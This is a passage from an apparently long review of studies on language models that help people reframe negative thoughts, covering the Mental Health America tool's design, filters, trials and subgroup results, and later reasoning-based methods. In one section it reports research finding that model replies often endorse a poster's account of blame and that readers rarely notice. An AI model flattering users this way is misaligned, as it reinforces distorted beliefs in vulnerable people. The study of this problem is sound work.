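The finding on positivity has had less follow-up. *Crisp* (2025), a project on supportive dialogues, reuses several of the seven attributes as rating criteria, but its description of positivity suggests that a highly positive reframe may improve a patient's mood and motivation more. The field study doesn't rule this out, because it measured choices rather than mood. People may pass over a very positive reframe that would have cheered them up, as the positive-thinking worksheet cheered up participants in Murphy and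 colleagues' experiment.

Studies that score reframes with another model can't establish which reframes people prefer. In *Cognitive Reframing via Large Language Models for Enhanced Linguistic Attributes*, Wang, Sharma and Kumar had language models revise their reframes repeatedly and reported gains in helpfulness, empathy and rationality, but GPT-4 did the scoring. Zhou and colleagues also relied mainly on a model's scores.

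Evidence from other cultures is similarly indirect. Demetry (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, asked 128 Arabic-speaking migrants and refugees, most of them living in Sweden, Denmark or Germany, to rate CBT exercises that either AI or a psychologist had translated and adapted. Participants rated the AI versions as more culturally relevant in the first of two ratings and no different in the second. They found the two versions about equally acceptable both times. Because they rated instructions for exercises rather than reframes, the experiment doesn't show whether they would prefer an empathic reframe to a cheerful one.

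A more basic problem with preferences is that people may not notice how a reply affects their thinking. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer almost 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for soothing, reframing, and endorsement, meaning agreement with the poster's account of why something happened or who is to blame. Both personas were more soothing than the default, but the therapist reframed more and endorsed less, while the friend reframed less and endorsed more.

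Ninety-four US adults rated a sample of these replies and found all three kinds about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. When asked to look for endorsement, a majority spotted only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Endorsement is hard to judge even with training, since those two raters had an agreement of just 0.40. It is also sometimes appropriate, as when the writer really has been treated unfairly. The adults were reading replies to other people's posts. Someone reading a reply about their own quarrel might find endorsement even harder to notice, because a reply that agrees with them would seem correct.

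## A reframing tool used by 15,531 people

Participants in the 2023 field study chose and rated reframes but weren't asked whether they felt better. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues measured this in a larger study on the same website. They built the reframe generator into a complete restructuring exercise and had people rate the strength of their emotion before and after it.

Mental Health America already offered self-help exercises, but young people had trouble finding and absorbing reframes without support, according to *Do-it-yourself tools*, its page describing the exercises. People who tried early prototypes of the new tool had the same difficulty. One wrote, "I find it hard to think of these reframes myself in the moment". The finished tool therefore uses a language model to help with two of the harder steps, naming the distortion and writing the reframe.

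### Five steps with one thought

The paper follows the struggling student who thinks "I'll never complete my PhD":

1. **Thought.** The student writes the thought down.
2. **Situation.** They describe what led to it: "My research project failed".
3. **Emotion.** They name the feeling, stress, and rate its strength as 9 out of 10.
4. **Distortion.** A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 ranks the likely distortions and shows a percentage for each, here catastrophizing at 70%, fortune telling at 23% and overgeneralizing at 7%. The student picks one or more and chooses catastrophizing.
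5. **Reframe.** GPT-3, guided by five similar cases from experts, suggests three reframes. The student picks one or writes their own, and can then edit it or ask for more suggestions.

The ranking model chooses among 13 categories, and its top choice matched the human label 62.98% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time if the categories were equally common. The model's mistakes matter less here than in a fully automatic system because the user makes the final choice. The student can also select both catastrophizing and fortune telling. But the percentages could mislead someone who is unsure, since showing 70% beside one label and 23% beside another makes them look like competing answers.

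The tool also explains each distortion and gives tips for responding to it. For catastrophizing, the tip is to remember that worst-case scenarios are very unlikely. This is reassuring but not always true, since some doctoral students don't finish their degrees.

In all three suggested reframes, the student accepts that the project failed. In one, the student adds that they can use the experience in future projects. In another, they are certain they will do better next time, which replaces one prediction with another. In the third, they are disappointed but believe they can finish if they keep working hard. The finished reframe in the paper's example opens like the first suggestion, with "I'm imagining the worst-case scenario", but ends with the point that the failed project produced useful hypotheses for the next one.

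Only the student could have known about those hypotheses. Editing a suggestion lets users add real evidence that the model lacks, a part of the exercise they miss if they accept the suggestion unchanged.

Users who want more help can ask for a reframe that relates more closely to their situation, sets out next steps, or offers support and validation. These options correspond to specificity, actionability and empathy, three of the attributes from the 2023 study. Users can add the new text to their reframe, replace the reframe with it, or take ideas from it.

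Some participants expected to chat with the model instead. Sharma and colleagues kept the worksheet format because therapists usually teach restructuring through a fixed sequence of questions, and because a list of distortions with expandable explanations is awkward to fit into a chat.

### Filters and a crisis line

Two filters checked the model's suggestions before users saw them. The first, from Microsoft's Azure service, looked for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The second, added by the team, discarded any suggestion that matched one of 50 text patterns for phrases such as "feeling suicidal" and "want to die". Before launch, the researchers also entered text that might provoke harmful suggestions and adjusted the filters based on the results.

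Users could flag any suggestion as inappropriate, and they received the contact details of a crisis line. The consent form warned that the model's text might upset them, that no human was actively monitoring the tool, and that they shouldn't use it as a cry for help.

The phrase filter could stop the model from writing about suicide, but it didn't help users who were thinking about suicide. Nobody monitored the tool, so those users would have had to contact the crisis line themselves. Because the filter relied on a list of phrases, it also couldn't detect hurtful suggestions written in ordinary words.

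### Who finished and how they felt

Of the 43,347 people who consented to take part in the study, 27,816 (64.17%) left before completing the final survey. The analysis covers the 15,531 who finished. Sharma and colleagues note that online self-help tools commonly lose between 70% and 99.5% of their users, so a 36% completion rate is good by that standard. But people who disliked the tool or felt worse while using it were probably more likely to leave, and the results don't include them.

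The main outcomes come from a still smaller group of 1,922 people, because the team ran several experiments at once with different participants. Of these, 1,300 (67.64%) reported a weaker negative emotion afterwards, 472 (24.56%) reported no change, and 150 (7.80%) felt worse. The average improvement was 1.90 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Of the 150 who felt worse, 108 moved by only one point.

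Participants also rated four statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement, shortened | Average | Share the paper counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| I believe in my reframe | 3.84 | 80.49% |
| It helped me deal with the thought | 3.33 | 65.65% |
| I will remember it next time | 3.52 | 70.49% |
| I learned how to deal with future negative thoughts | 3.39 | 67.38% |

The high score for belief is encouraging, since a reframe people don't believe is unlikely to help for long. The score for helpfulness is only slightly above the midpoint. The last two statements are predictions, and nobody checked later whether people remembered the reframe or used the skill. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that too much assistance might deprive users of the practice they need to learn the skill. To find out, they would have to follow users over time and ask whether they catch and reframe negative thoughts on their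 own.

People who rated their initial emotion above 7 improved by 2.13 points, compared with 0.95 for everyone else. The paper suggests that people in greater distress may benefit more from restructuring. But they also had more room to improve, and people who rate their feelings at an especially bad moment tend to report less intense feelings soon afterwards whatever they do. Their helpfulness ratings for the reframes support this more cautious reading, averaging 3.09 against 3.49 from people with milder emotions. If better reframes had caused the extra relief, one would expect the more distressed group to give the higher ratings.

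The published averages for these two groups are also not quite consistent. An overall improvement of 1.90 implies that about 80% of participants started above 7, while the averages for the four statements imply that only about 40% did. The outcome questions were optional, so different people may have answered different ones.

### What the randomized trials compared

To find out which parts of the tool mattered, the team randomly gave some visitors a version with a particular feature and others a version without it.

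| Feature | Participants | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the situation | 1,636 | Helpfulness 3.31 | Helpfulness 3.22 |
| Question about the emotion | 4,016 | Relatability 3.72 | Relatability 3.87 |
| Definitions, examples and tips | 1,850 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Options for refining the reframe | 2,165 | Relief 2.19 points | Relief 1.77 points |

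The question about the situation made reframes slightly more helpful, which makes sense because the generator uses the answer. The gain was less than a tenth of a point. The question didn't make more people leave, although extra questions often do.

Asking about emotion made people believe in their reframes less. This is statistically the strongest result of the four, and the researchers hadn't expected it. They attribute it to the generator ignoring people's answers. Someone who tells the tool they feel ashamed may expect the suggestions to mention shame, and be disappointed when they don't. The model used in the study had no suitable training examples with emotions attached, but a current model could take the answer into account without any, so the result may not hold for a newer version of the tool.

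The teaching material made no measurable difference, even to how much people felt they had learned. Participants commented that they liked the definitions and examples. Reading a few explanations during a five-minute exercise may be pleasant without teaching much, or the benefit may appear only when people try to reframe another thought later.

The options for refining a reframe had the largest effect, adding 0.42 points of relief. Only 38.6% of the people who had these options used them. If the options helped only the people who used them, those people gained about 1.1 points on average (0.42 / 0.386), which is a lot for one or two extra suggestions. But the study found no significant difference in relief between people who used the options and people who had them but didn't.

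These results are compatible if people who asked for more help had harder problems, so that the extra suggestions only brought them level with the others. Just knowing that more help was available might also have been comforting. But the effect on relief could be partly luck, since its p-value was 0.019 and the options made no significant difference to the other four outcomes.

People who asked for next steps reported better results on all five outcomes than other participants in the same analysis. Those who asked for support and validation had more relief (2.23 against 1.83 points) and found their reframes more helpful. Asking for a more personal reframe made no significant difference. As with the 2023 ratings, the comparison can't show that actionable suggestions caused the better results, because people with more solvable problems may have been more likely to ask for them.

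### No version without the model

Every version in these trials included a language model, so the trials can measure the effect of adding a question or a button but not the effect of the model itself. This design therefore doesn't support the abstract's claim that the system helps 65% of participants overcome negative thoughts.

Much of the relief might have occurred without a model. Writing down a thought, naming an emotion, or spending a few minutes on a quiet task may be calming in itself. People often visit a mental health website when they feel particularly bad, so many would probably have felt somewhat better soon anyway. Some may have given a lower second rating because they had just completed an exercise meant to help. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, negative feelings fell after people filled in an ordinary worksheet.

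A trial would need two more groups to separate these explanations. One would complete the same steps without the model's suggestions, and comparing it with users of the full tool would show how much the model contributes. The other would do nothing, or something neutral, to show how much people improve with time. Some later trials of other systems have included an untreated group.

Most of the materials for the first comparison already exist. Mental Health America has hosted a study version of the exercise that asks for a thought, emotion, situation and reframe, and ends with the same four statements to rate. It then refers users to an "expanded version" in which AI helps with the reframe. Randomly assigning users to one version or the other would come close to measuring what the AI adds.

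### People it helped less

Sharma and colleagues also compared results by type of problem. They sorted 500 thoughts and situations into 16 types by hand and fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify the rest, which it did with 73% accuracy. They compared each group with the average for all participants in the analysis.

| Group | Participants | Relief | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants in the analysis | | 1.89 | 3.19 |
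| Work | 258 | 2.31 | 3.54 |
| Parenting | 36 | 2.06 | 3.69 |
| Loneliness | 146 | 1.56 | 2.74 |
| Hopelessness | 70 | 1.11 | 2.66 |
| Men | 258 | 2.19 | 2.95 |
| Ages 13 to 14 | 146 | 1.84 | 2.94 |
| Ages 15 to 17 | 149 | 1.64 | 2.68 |

The paper compares 41 groups on five outcomes, and about ten of these 205 comparisons would look significant by chance. The results for hopelessness and loneliness are unlikely to be due to chance, because people with hopeless thoughts did significantly worse on all five outcomes and lonely people did significantly worse on four.

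Some lonely people may have had no distortion to correct. "I feel like no one is with me" can accurately describe someone's life, and if it does, a different interpretation won't give them company. The tool's thirteenth category is for negative feelings that aren't distortions, and its example is "I am feeling lonely". The tip for this category is to think about what one can control and be grateful for, which might seem dismissive to someone who has no friends nearby.

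Hopeless thoughts like "I will never be better" are difficult for a different reason. Such a thought is a prediction that could be wrong, but there is often no single recent event behind it, so the user has less evidence to examine and the model has less to write about. People with such thoughts may also have been more depressed than the others, and so might have done worse with any brief exercise. Participants with complicated problems described the suggestions as superficial, artificial or hard to relate to.

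Men rated the reframes as less helpful than average and felt they had learned less, but their emotional relief was 2.19 points, slightly more than women's 1.92. The paper links the lower ratings to earlier research on how language models underemphasize men's mental health. That could be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why men felt as much relief as women. Men may be less inclined to credit the tool.

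Under-18s rated their reframes as less helpful, believable and memorable than average, and felt they had learned less. Participants with only a middle-school education had similar results, but many of them were probably children too young to have finished school.

### Simpler words for teenagers

The researchers noticed that teenagers wrote their thoughts and reframes in simpler language than adults did. For another randomized trial, they had GPT-3 rewrite its suggestions in more casual language that a fifth grader (usually aged 10 or 11) could understand. Half of the participants got the rewritten suggestions.

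Among 148 participants aged 13 and 14, the average helpfulness rating was 3.17 with the simpler suggestions and 2.77 with the originals, a gain of 14.44%. Belief in the reframe also rose, from 3.72 to 4.04. In a separate group of 174 participants aged 15 to 17, helpfulness rose from 2.76 to 3.19, which matches the overall average in the subgroup analysis. The 760 adults showed no significant difference, though some said they would prefer a less casual style.

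This is stronger evidence than the subgroup results because participants were randomly assigned to a wording. But the improvement was in how teenagers rated the reframes, and the paper reports no significant gain in emotional relief.

It's also unclear which change the teenagers liked. In one example, the original reframe ends with developing meaningful relationships and appreciating oneself. The rewrite recommends "amazing friendships" and adds "But you know what?" It uses easier words, but it's also almost twice as long, warmer, and more enthusiastic. The teenagers may have responded to the tone more than to the reading level.

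Simpler wording can't fix a reframe whose content is poor. Someone had written that they were going to fail in school and that their body would never change. The original suggestion mentioned improving their physical health, and the simpler version said they could do things to make their body healthier. Both imply that something is wrong with the person's body, although the thought doesn't mention ill health. A teenager who is unhappy with their appearance could read either version as agreeing with them.

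### Suggestions that repeat the insult

Users flagged 301 of 46,593 suggestions as inappropriate, or 0.65%. In a few dozen cases, the model had repeated the user's self-criticism. One person wrote "I'm a failure", and the model suggested, "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best." The quotation marks soften the word a little, but the suggestion still includes the idea that the person may be a failure.

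The problem is difficult to filter out because repetition is often useful. A reframe that mentions the lost contest or the failed project is clearly about this person's problem. Sharma and colleagues want future systems to distinguish details worth repeating from those better left out. Mentioning an event is usually safe, but repeating a negative judgment of the person can reinforce it. A simple check could look for insults that users had directed at themselves, but it would have to allow sentences such as "One failed project doesn't make me a failure".

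None of the flagged suggestions mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the filters probably worked as intended. The low rate of flags is weaker evidence that the other suggestions were suitable, because people who saw a poor suggestion could choose another without reporting it, as in the 2023 study. The total of 46,593 is exactly three times 15,531, which suggests that the team counted three suggestions for each person who finished. If so, the total leaves out suggestions shown to people who quit. But Sharma and colleagues found that people who flagged something were not significantly more likely to quit.

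### Taking part without a parent's permission

Anyone who confirmed that they were at least 13 could take part. Of the 941 people whose ages appear in the subgroup results, 295 (31%) were under 18. Minors gave their own agreement, and the university's ethics board waived the usual requirement for a parent's permission.

The researchers included minors in the study because many were already using similar exercises on the website, so excluding them would have denied them a possibly useful tool without making them safer. They supported the waiver of parental permission because teenagers may be uncomfortable telling their parents that they are distressed, and having to ask would reduce their autonomy. Contacting the parents of anonymous visitors would also have been impractical.

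These are good reasons not to require permission, especially for a teenager whose negative thoughts are about their parents. But without permission or a human monitoring the tool, there might be no adult who knew that a 13-year-old was using it or how they reacted. A crisis line is useful in an emergency, but a teenager upset by a suggestion about their body is unlikely to call one. The paper gives only average results by age, so it doesn't show how many of the people who felt worse were minors.

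However, if the study had excluded minors, the researchers wouldn't have learned that the tool worked less well for them, or that simpler suggestions might help. Teenagers would probably have kept using self-help exercises anyway, without anyone knowing which ones suited them.

### The tool since 2024

Mental Health America still offers the tool. Its *Take a Mental Health Test* page, last updated in September 2026, links to it as "Changing Thoughts with an AI Assistant". Its *DIY Tools* page describes it as a virtual assistant that can help people reframe negative thoughts and "practice hopeful thinking". The organization also has a page for Spanish speakers, *Cambiar de opinión con un asistente de inteligencia artificial*, though the introduction is almost entirely in English.

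More than 160,000 people have used the tool, according to *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026). Tim Althoff, who helped create the tool, is a coauthor of the paper. The paper reviews 135 language-technology studies on mental health and finds that half relied only on automatic measures such as BLEU or accuracy. The 2024 study was unusually thorough by comparison, and Arnaout and colleagues present it as a model of evaluation and credit it with consistent effects. But their criteria for interventions include whether the benefit lasts, and the study measured outcomes only at the end of the session.

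In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the same exercise with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model from 2025. They used it as the baseline for evaluating GUIDE, a system that designs a different exercise for each person. The person first answers questions about their situation and how much control they have over it. GUIDE then generates three possible exercises, uses a model to choose the best, and assembles it from parts such as text boxes, audio messages and timers.

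The 237 participants were computer science students, most of them men, who received a course bonus for taking part. On a scale from 1 to 5, their stress about their situation fell by 0.35 points with the restructuring exercise and by 0.65 with GUIDE, a statistically significant difference. They were also more willing to use an activity like GUIDE's again (3.26 against 2.90 out of 5). They rated the two as equally personalized, even though GUIDE had built its exercises around their answers.

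The systems differed in too many ways for the trial to show why GUIDE did better. GUIDE could offer practical steps as well as restructuring, and about three quarters of its sessions included practical steps. These might suit problems that a new interpretation can't solve, such as loneliness. But the 17 people who got only restructuring from GUIDE improved by 0.88 points, more than the GUIDE average. They aren't directly comparable with the 115 people who got the older exercise regardless of their problem, because GUIDE had picked restructuring for them when it seemed to fit their situation. Restructuring may work better when it suits the problem, though 17 people are too few to establish that.

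Bhattacharjee and colleagues also took more precautions than the 2024 study did. They reviewed participants' responses by hand every day and had a plan for contacting anyone who seemed at risk, which is feasible with 250 students but much harder with 160,000 anonymous visitors. Their trial didn't include a group without a language model either. It is evidence that GUIDE reduces stress more than the restructuring exercise does, but the 0.35-point fall could still be what any student would report after thinking about a problem for a few minutes.

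## Making the model reason before it reframes

The generator behind Mental Health America's tool takes a thought and a situation and writes a reframe straight away. A therapist would first ask what the client concluded and why. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make models work some of this out before they answer. Some give the model detailed instructions from psychologists, some train it on written-out reasoning, and some use models already trained to reason.

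### Six judgements about a situation

*Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from appraisal theory. According to the theory, people judge a situation along many dimensions, such as who is responsible and whether they can cope, and their emotions depend on those judgements. This is why similar events upset people in different ways. In the paper's example, Andy and Betty have each been through a breakup. Andy feels guilty because he thinks it was his fault, while Betty feels angry because she thinks her partner treated her unfairly. A friend might therefore remind Andy that a relationship takes effort from both partners, but suggest that Betty treat the breakup as a chance to reflect.

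An earlier review listed 47 of these dimensions. The team picked six that cover a wide range of everyday situations, and psychologists wrote an instruction for each. The team called the set RESORT.

| Dimension | What the person is judging | What the instruction tells the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-responsibility | Did I cause this? | Ease misplaced blame, or kindly point out responsibility the person overlooks |
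| Problem-focused coping | Can I deal with the consequences? | Break the controllable part into steps, like a to-do list |
| Attentional activity | Do I need to keep attending to this? | Ask whether it deserves attention and, if not, suggest something easier |
| Emotion-focused coping | Can I handle how this makes me feel? | Find ways to reduce the feeling and avoid what triggers it |
| Control | Can I control what is happening? | Judge this from outside, then suggest acting, getting help or taking a break |
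| Consistency with values | Does this fit what I believe in? | Consider other people's views and possible misunderstandings |

The instruction on responsibility applies whether or not the person is at fault, so the model should point out when someone has been rude to a friend. The instruction on avoiding triggers is more doubtful, because therapists often treat anxiety by having people face what they fear, and a quarter of the posts in the study came from an anxiety forum.

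The model receives a Reddit post *P* and the instruction *C* for one dimension, and writes a reply *r*. It can stop there, or go through all six dimensions and revise its reply each time:

*r*(*d*) = Model(*P*, *r*(*d* − 1), *C*(*d*))

In some versions, the model first rates how the post's writer judges the situation on that dimension and explains its rating. This step most resembles reasoning. For comparison, the team also gave the model a generic request to help the writer reappraise the situation.

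One person had been in therapy twice a week for almost two years. Their anxiety grew worse as they realized how chaotic their childhood had been, and they wondered if they were "doing this therapy thing all wrong". After going through the full procedure, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied that more anxiety can be part of healing and doesn't mean the person is doing therapy wrong. It suggested that they ask whether the painful topics deserve their energy, set small goals with their therapist, and get extra support from loved ones.

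The advice is reasonable and clearly reflects the instructions on attention, control and coping. But the model had no information on whether this person's anxiety was part of healing. For comparison, a psychology doctoral student on the team wrote a reply suggesting that after two years it might be time to find a new therapist.

### What the psychologists' ratings measured

Four psychologists with master's degrees or doctorates rated 225 replies, with two of them rating each reply. They scored each one from 1 to 10 for alignment with the RESORT instructions and from 1 to 5 for empathy. The table gives alignment first and then empathy. Both guided versions include the step of rating the writer's judgement.

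| Model | Generic request | Guided, one dimension | Guided, all six in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.88 / 3.31 | 7.12 / 3.50 | 8.31 / 4.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.25 / 3.88 | 7.69 / 3.81 | 6.44 / 3.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.36 / 2.86 | 6.71 / 2.79 | 5.71 / 3.14 |

The doctoral student's replies scored 5.79 and 3.79. The most upvoted Reddit comments scored 2.75 and 2.00, and the psychologists considered 39% of them harmful. One commenter described treating their anxiety with CBD, a cannabis extract, and using coffee to counter the drowsiness.

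The alignment scores don't show that guided replies are better for the reader. The psychologists scored each reply against almost the same text that the guided models had received, which the unguided models and the Reddit commenters had never seen. In one example, a parent asked whether to tell the other children at a day camp about their son's Asperger's. The assigned dimension was responsibility, so the model told the parent they didn't need to reassess their responsibility, though the parent hadn't expressed any guilt. The evaluator still praised the reply for addressing the standards.

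Empathy is a fairer comparison, but the benefit is less clear. With guidance on one dimension, empathy scores hardly differed from those for the generic request. With guidance on all six, they rose by almost a point for GPT-4 Turbo but fell for Llama 2. Each combination of model and prompt also has only seven or eight replies, since the 184 replies are split across three models and eight versions of the prompt.

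The psychologists' instructions seem to have helped more than the extra analysis. When Mistral went through all six instructions without first rating the writer's judgement, it scored 7.43 for alignment and 3.71 for empathy, well above its scores with the rating step. But GPT-4 Turbo did better with the rating step. Asking the models to keep improving their replies, with no guidance, lowered all three models' empathy scores.

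Writing such instructions takes expert time. In *SPRI*, Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had models write their own principles for each post, with one of the RESORT instructions as an example. A second model scored the principles from 1 to 5, and the first revised them until they reached 4 or had gone through four rounds. The reply then went through the same loop. On 30 Reddit posts, this raised alignment by an average of 6.1% over the generic request, compared with 11.3% for the experts' instructions. The models' own principles therefore brought only about half the gain, though the paper calls the two comparable.

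GPT-4 did the scoring in that experiment. In the RESORT study, its chance-corrected agreement with the psychologists on alignment was 0.21, compared with 0.45 among the psychologists themselves.

### Questions between the thought and the reframe

*Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* adds the intermediate steps between a negative thought and its reframe to the training data. Therapists use Socratic questioning to help clients examine a belief without telling them what to conclude. Existing datasets contain thoughts and reframes but not the questions, so the team used GPT-4 to generate both the questions and the client's answers. GPT-4 worked from three examples based on clinical literature and used six types of question.

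One person in the data has no job and thinks, "I am a failure." The human reframe is that many people are out of work and their worth doesn't depend on employment. GPT-4 connected the two as follows:

1. **Clarification.** Asked what they mean by failure, the person explains that they can't get a job however hard they try.
2. **Assumptions.** They feel that being out of work does make them a failure.
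3. **Other perspectives.** They concede that they may not have found the right job yet, or that the job market may be difficult.
4. **Evidence.** They remember being good at projects and teamwork in school.
5. **Implications.** They admit that this makes them feel a little less like a failure.
6. **The question itself.** They suppose that their worth might not depend on employment, but find it hard to see it that way.
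7. **Clarification again.** They now describe themselves as someone having a tough time but "not a complete failure".

The evidence about school is the most persuasive part, but GPT-4 made it up. A real person might have hated group projects. The human-written reframe doesn't mention school, because its writer never saw these answers. GPT-4 had the finished reframe in its prompt and wrote reasoning that would lead to it.

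The team then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to write the questions and answers *s* before the reframe *r*. Given the thought *t* and any background *ψ*, such as a situation or persona, the model learns

*p*(*s*, *r* | *t*, *ψ*) = *p*(*s* | *t*, *ψ*) × *p*(*r* | *t*, *ψ*, *s*)

When given a new thought, the model has to invent both sides of the conversation, so the reframe rests partly on answers the person never gave. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* avoids this by having its model ask the user one question at a time.

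The table shows Mistral's results with ordinary fine-tuning and with the questions added. Positivity is the average rise in a sentiment score from the thought to the reframe.

| Dataset | BLEU, ordinary | BLEU, with questions | Positivity, ordinary | Positivity, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Psychology Frames | 15.1 | 15.9 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PATTERNREFRAME | 74.1 | 75.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
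| Sharma and colleagues' expert reframes | 30.0 | 31.7 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Every score went up, including Llama's, but not by much. BLEU rose by about 1.5 points on average across both models. The paper describes BLEU as comparing the reframe with the original thought to show that the meaning survived. By that definition, a model can raise its score by repeating more of the negative thought. A more positive reframe isn't clearly better either, since visitors to Mental Health America chose the more positive version less often.

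Two computer science students also compared 100 pairs of reframes. They preferred Mistral trained on questions to ordinary Mistral more than 65% of the time, with about 30% ties, and to ChatGPT a little over half the time. In the printed example, a researcher whose paper was rejected thinks they will never succeed. Ordinary Mistral wrote, "I will learn from the feedback and grow." The version trained on questions wrote that disappointment is normal and added, "I can use this experience to learn and grow." The second reframe is warmer, which may explain the preference. But neither disputes the researcher's prediction, which the questions were supposed to make the model examine.

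The gain may come from GPT-4's sympathetic tone rather than from reasoning, since Mistral with questions had trained on many pages of GPT-4's writing and ordinary Mistral had not. A control model trained on GPT-4 text of similar length, but without the questioning, would separate the two explanations.

The team also tested whether the questions and answers contain useful information, by measuring how much easier they make it to predict the human reframe:

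log *p*(*r* | *t*, *ψ*, *s*) − log *p*(*r* | *t*, *ψ*)

The average score was above zero on all three datasets. But GPT-4 was given the human reframe and could reuse its ideas. In one example, a student expects a bad grade, and the human reframe includes asking for help. The invented answers end with the same plan. We would therefore expect a positive score even if the questioning added no insight.

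### A score of 95.6% on disputed labels

*Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Qi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting a model to reason. The study used 1,000 items, about 100 for each distortion, from PATTERNREFRAME, the dataset of thoughts that crowdworkers wrote for invented personas.

Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were ordinary chat models, while others, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were trained to reason before answering. The team also gave the older GPT-3.5 four reasoning prompts. One asks it to think step by step. Self-consistency generates several answers and keeps the most consistent one, and tree of thoughts explores branching lines of reasoning. Diagnosis of Thought separates facts from interpretations before naming the distortion.

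| Model and prompt | Accuracy, naming the distortion | ROUGE, writing a distorted thought | ROUGE, reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.425 | 0.150 | 0.287 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.146 | 0.283 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.527 | 0.142 | 0.228 |
| o1 | 0.560 | 0.090 | 0.126 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 0.395 | 0.147 | 0.196 |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 0.419 | 0.147 | 0.307 |
| GPT-3.5, tree of thoughts | 0.434 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
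| GPT-3.5, Diagnosis of Thought | 0.956 | 0.271 | 0.267 |

GPT-3.5 made about 44 mistakes in 1,000 with Diagnosis of Thought, compared with 575 without it. No other reasoning prompt changed the model's accuracy by more than three percentage points. Qi and colleagues conclude that a prompt designed for the task can far outperform models trained to reason.

That is hard to believe, because the people who labelled these thoughts for Maddela and colleagues had an agreement of only 0.355. High accuracy is still possible, since the correct answer may be the distortion the writer was assigned rather than the one readers would choose. But many thoughts fit two distortions equally well, and in those cases the text gives little clue to which one was assigned. The same method had improved ChatGPT's classification of patients' messages only slightly.

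Models have scored this high on other data. Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers that were about 97% accurate at identifying how people explain events. But each decision had only two options, and the classifiers had trained on thousands of similar examples. A language model had also written the explanations to fit their labels, which left such obvious clues that a simple program based on word frequencies reached 91%. GPT-3.5 had no comparable training, and if PATTERNREFRAME contained clues that obvious, the stronger models should have found them too.

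A simpler explanation for the result would be that the prompt leaked the answer. The paper prints the plain prompt for naming the distortion, which contains the persona, the thought, a list of definitions and a blank for the answer, and none of this gives the answer away. The paper doesn't print the Diagnosis of Thought prompt, so readers can't tell from the text whether that one leaked the answer.

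The other results make a leak more likely. When the task was to write a distorted thought, Diagnosis of Thought nearly doubled GPT-3.5's ROUGE score, while no other method improved on the plain prompt. But Diagnosis of Thought analyses an existing thought, and in this task the model should have had only a persona and a distortion. If the analysis was based on the complete record, it would have revealed the distortion in the first task and the human-written thought in this one. In the reframing task, the model is supposed to receive both, so the analysis would have revealed nothing new, and the method did not improve results there.

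This is only an inference from the pattern of scores. Memorized data is a less likely explanation, because it would have helped GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt too. Publishing the full prompt and rerunning it with the answers removed could settle the question. Until then, the 0.956 score isn't good evidence that this prompt solves naming distortions.

### Why o1 scored so low for reframing

By ROUGE score, o1 was the worst model in the comparison at reframing, and GPT-3.5 with self-consistency was the best. Three of the four reasoning prompts lowered GPT-3.5's score, which contradicts the paper's general conclusion that reasoning prompts beat everything else. But ROUGE measures how many words a reframe shares with a reference text, and nobody rated the reframes themselves.

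The crowdworkers who wrote the references often kept the start of the thought and changed the end. In one item, a parent whose child wants a sibling thinks, "I bet they think I'm a horrible parent for stopping at one child." The human reframe keeps the opening words about the child's wish and adds that the parent is grateful to focus on one child, but it doesn't address the mind reading. A model's reframe such as "I'm only guessing at what my child thinks of me" would address that distortion better but share few words with the reference.

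Length matters too. Researchers usually report ROUGE as a balance between how much of the reference appears in the model's text and how much of the model's text appears in the reference. For single words, this works out as

2 × shared words / (words in the reference + words in the model's text)

The reference for the parent has 19 words. Suppose a model wrote those words and added 41 more, perhaps suggesting that the parent talk to the child. Its score would fall from 1 to 2 × 19 / (19 + 60) = 0.48, even though its response still contained the whole reference. Qi and colleagues found that methods producing more text tended to score lower for reframing, though the length measured for reasoning models may include the reasoning as well as the reframe.

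A different measure in the same study supports this explanation. It compares numerical representations of whole sentences, so it depends less on exact wording. o1 scored 0.886, close to plain GPT-3.5's 0.902 and above GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning (0.872) or tree of thoughts (0.859), both of which scored higher than o1 on ROUGE. So o1's reframes were probably closer in meaning to the human ones than their ROUGE scores suggest, although similarity to a crowdworker's reframe is a poor test of quality.

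One real fault may be that a few of o1's outputs were blank or unusable. That could explain why its BERTScores varied about seven times as much as most other models' did. If about 2.4% of the outputs scored zero and the rest scored about 0.886, the average and spread would be almost exactly what the paper reports. Leaving those outputs out would raise o1's ROUGE only from 0.126 to about 0.129, so they can't explain its low ROUGE score.

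The study's last task has the same weakness. Models had to use a given strategy, such as optimism, and their ROUGE scores were mostly lower than for ordinary reframing. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that even advanced models can't reliably follow a strategy, but no one checked whether the reframes used the strategy. The printed prompt for ordinary reframing also has a line for the strategy. If the team filled it in, the two tasks were nearly the same.

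### Results from newer models

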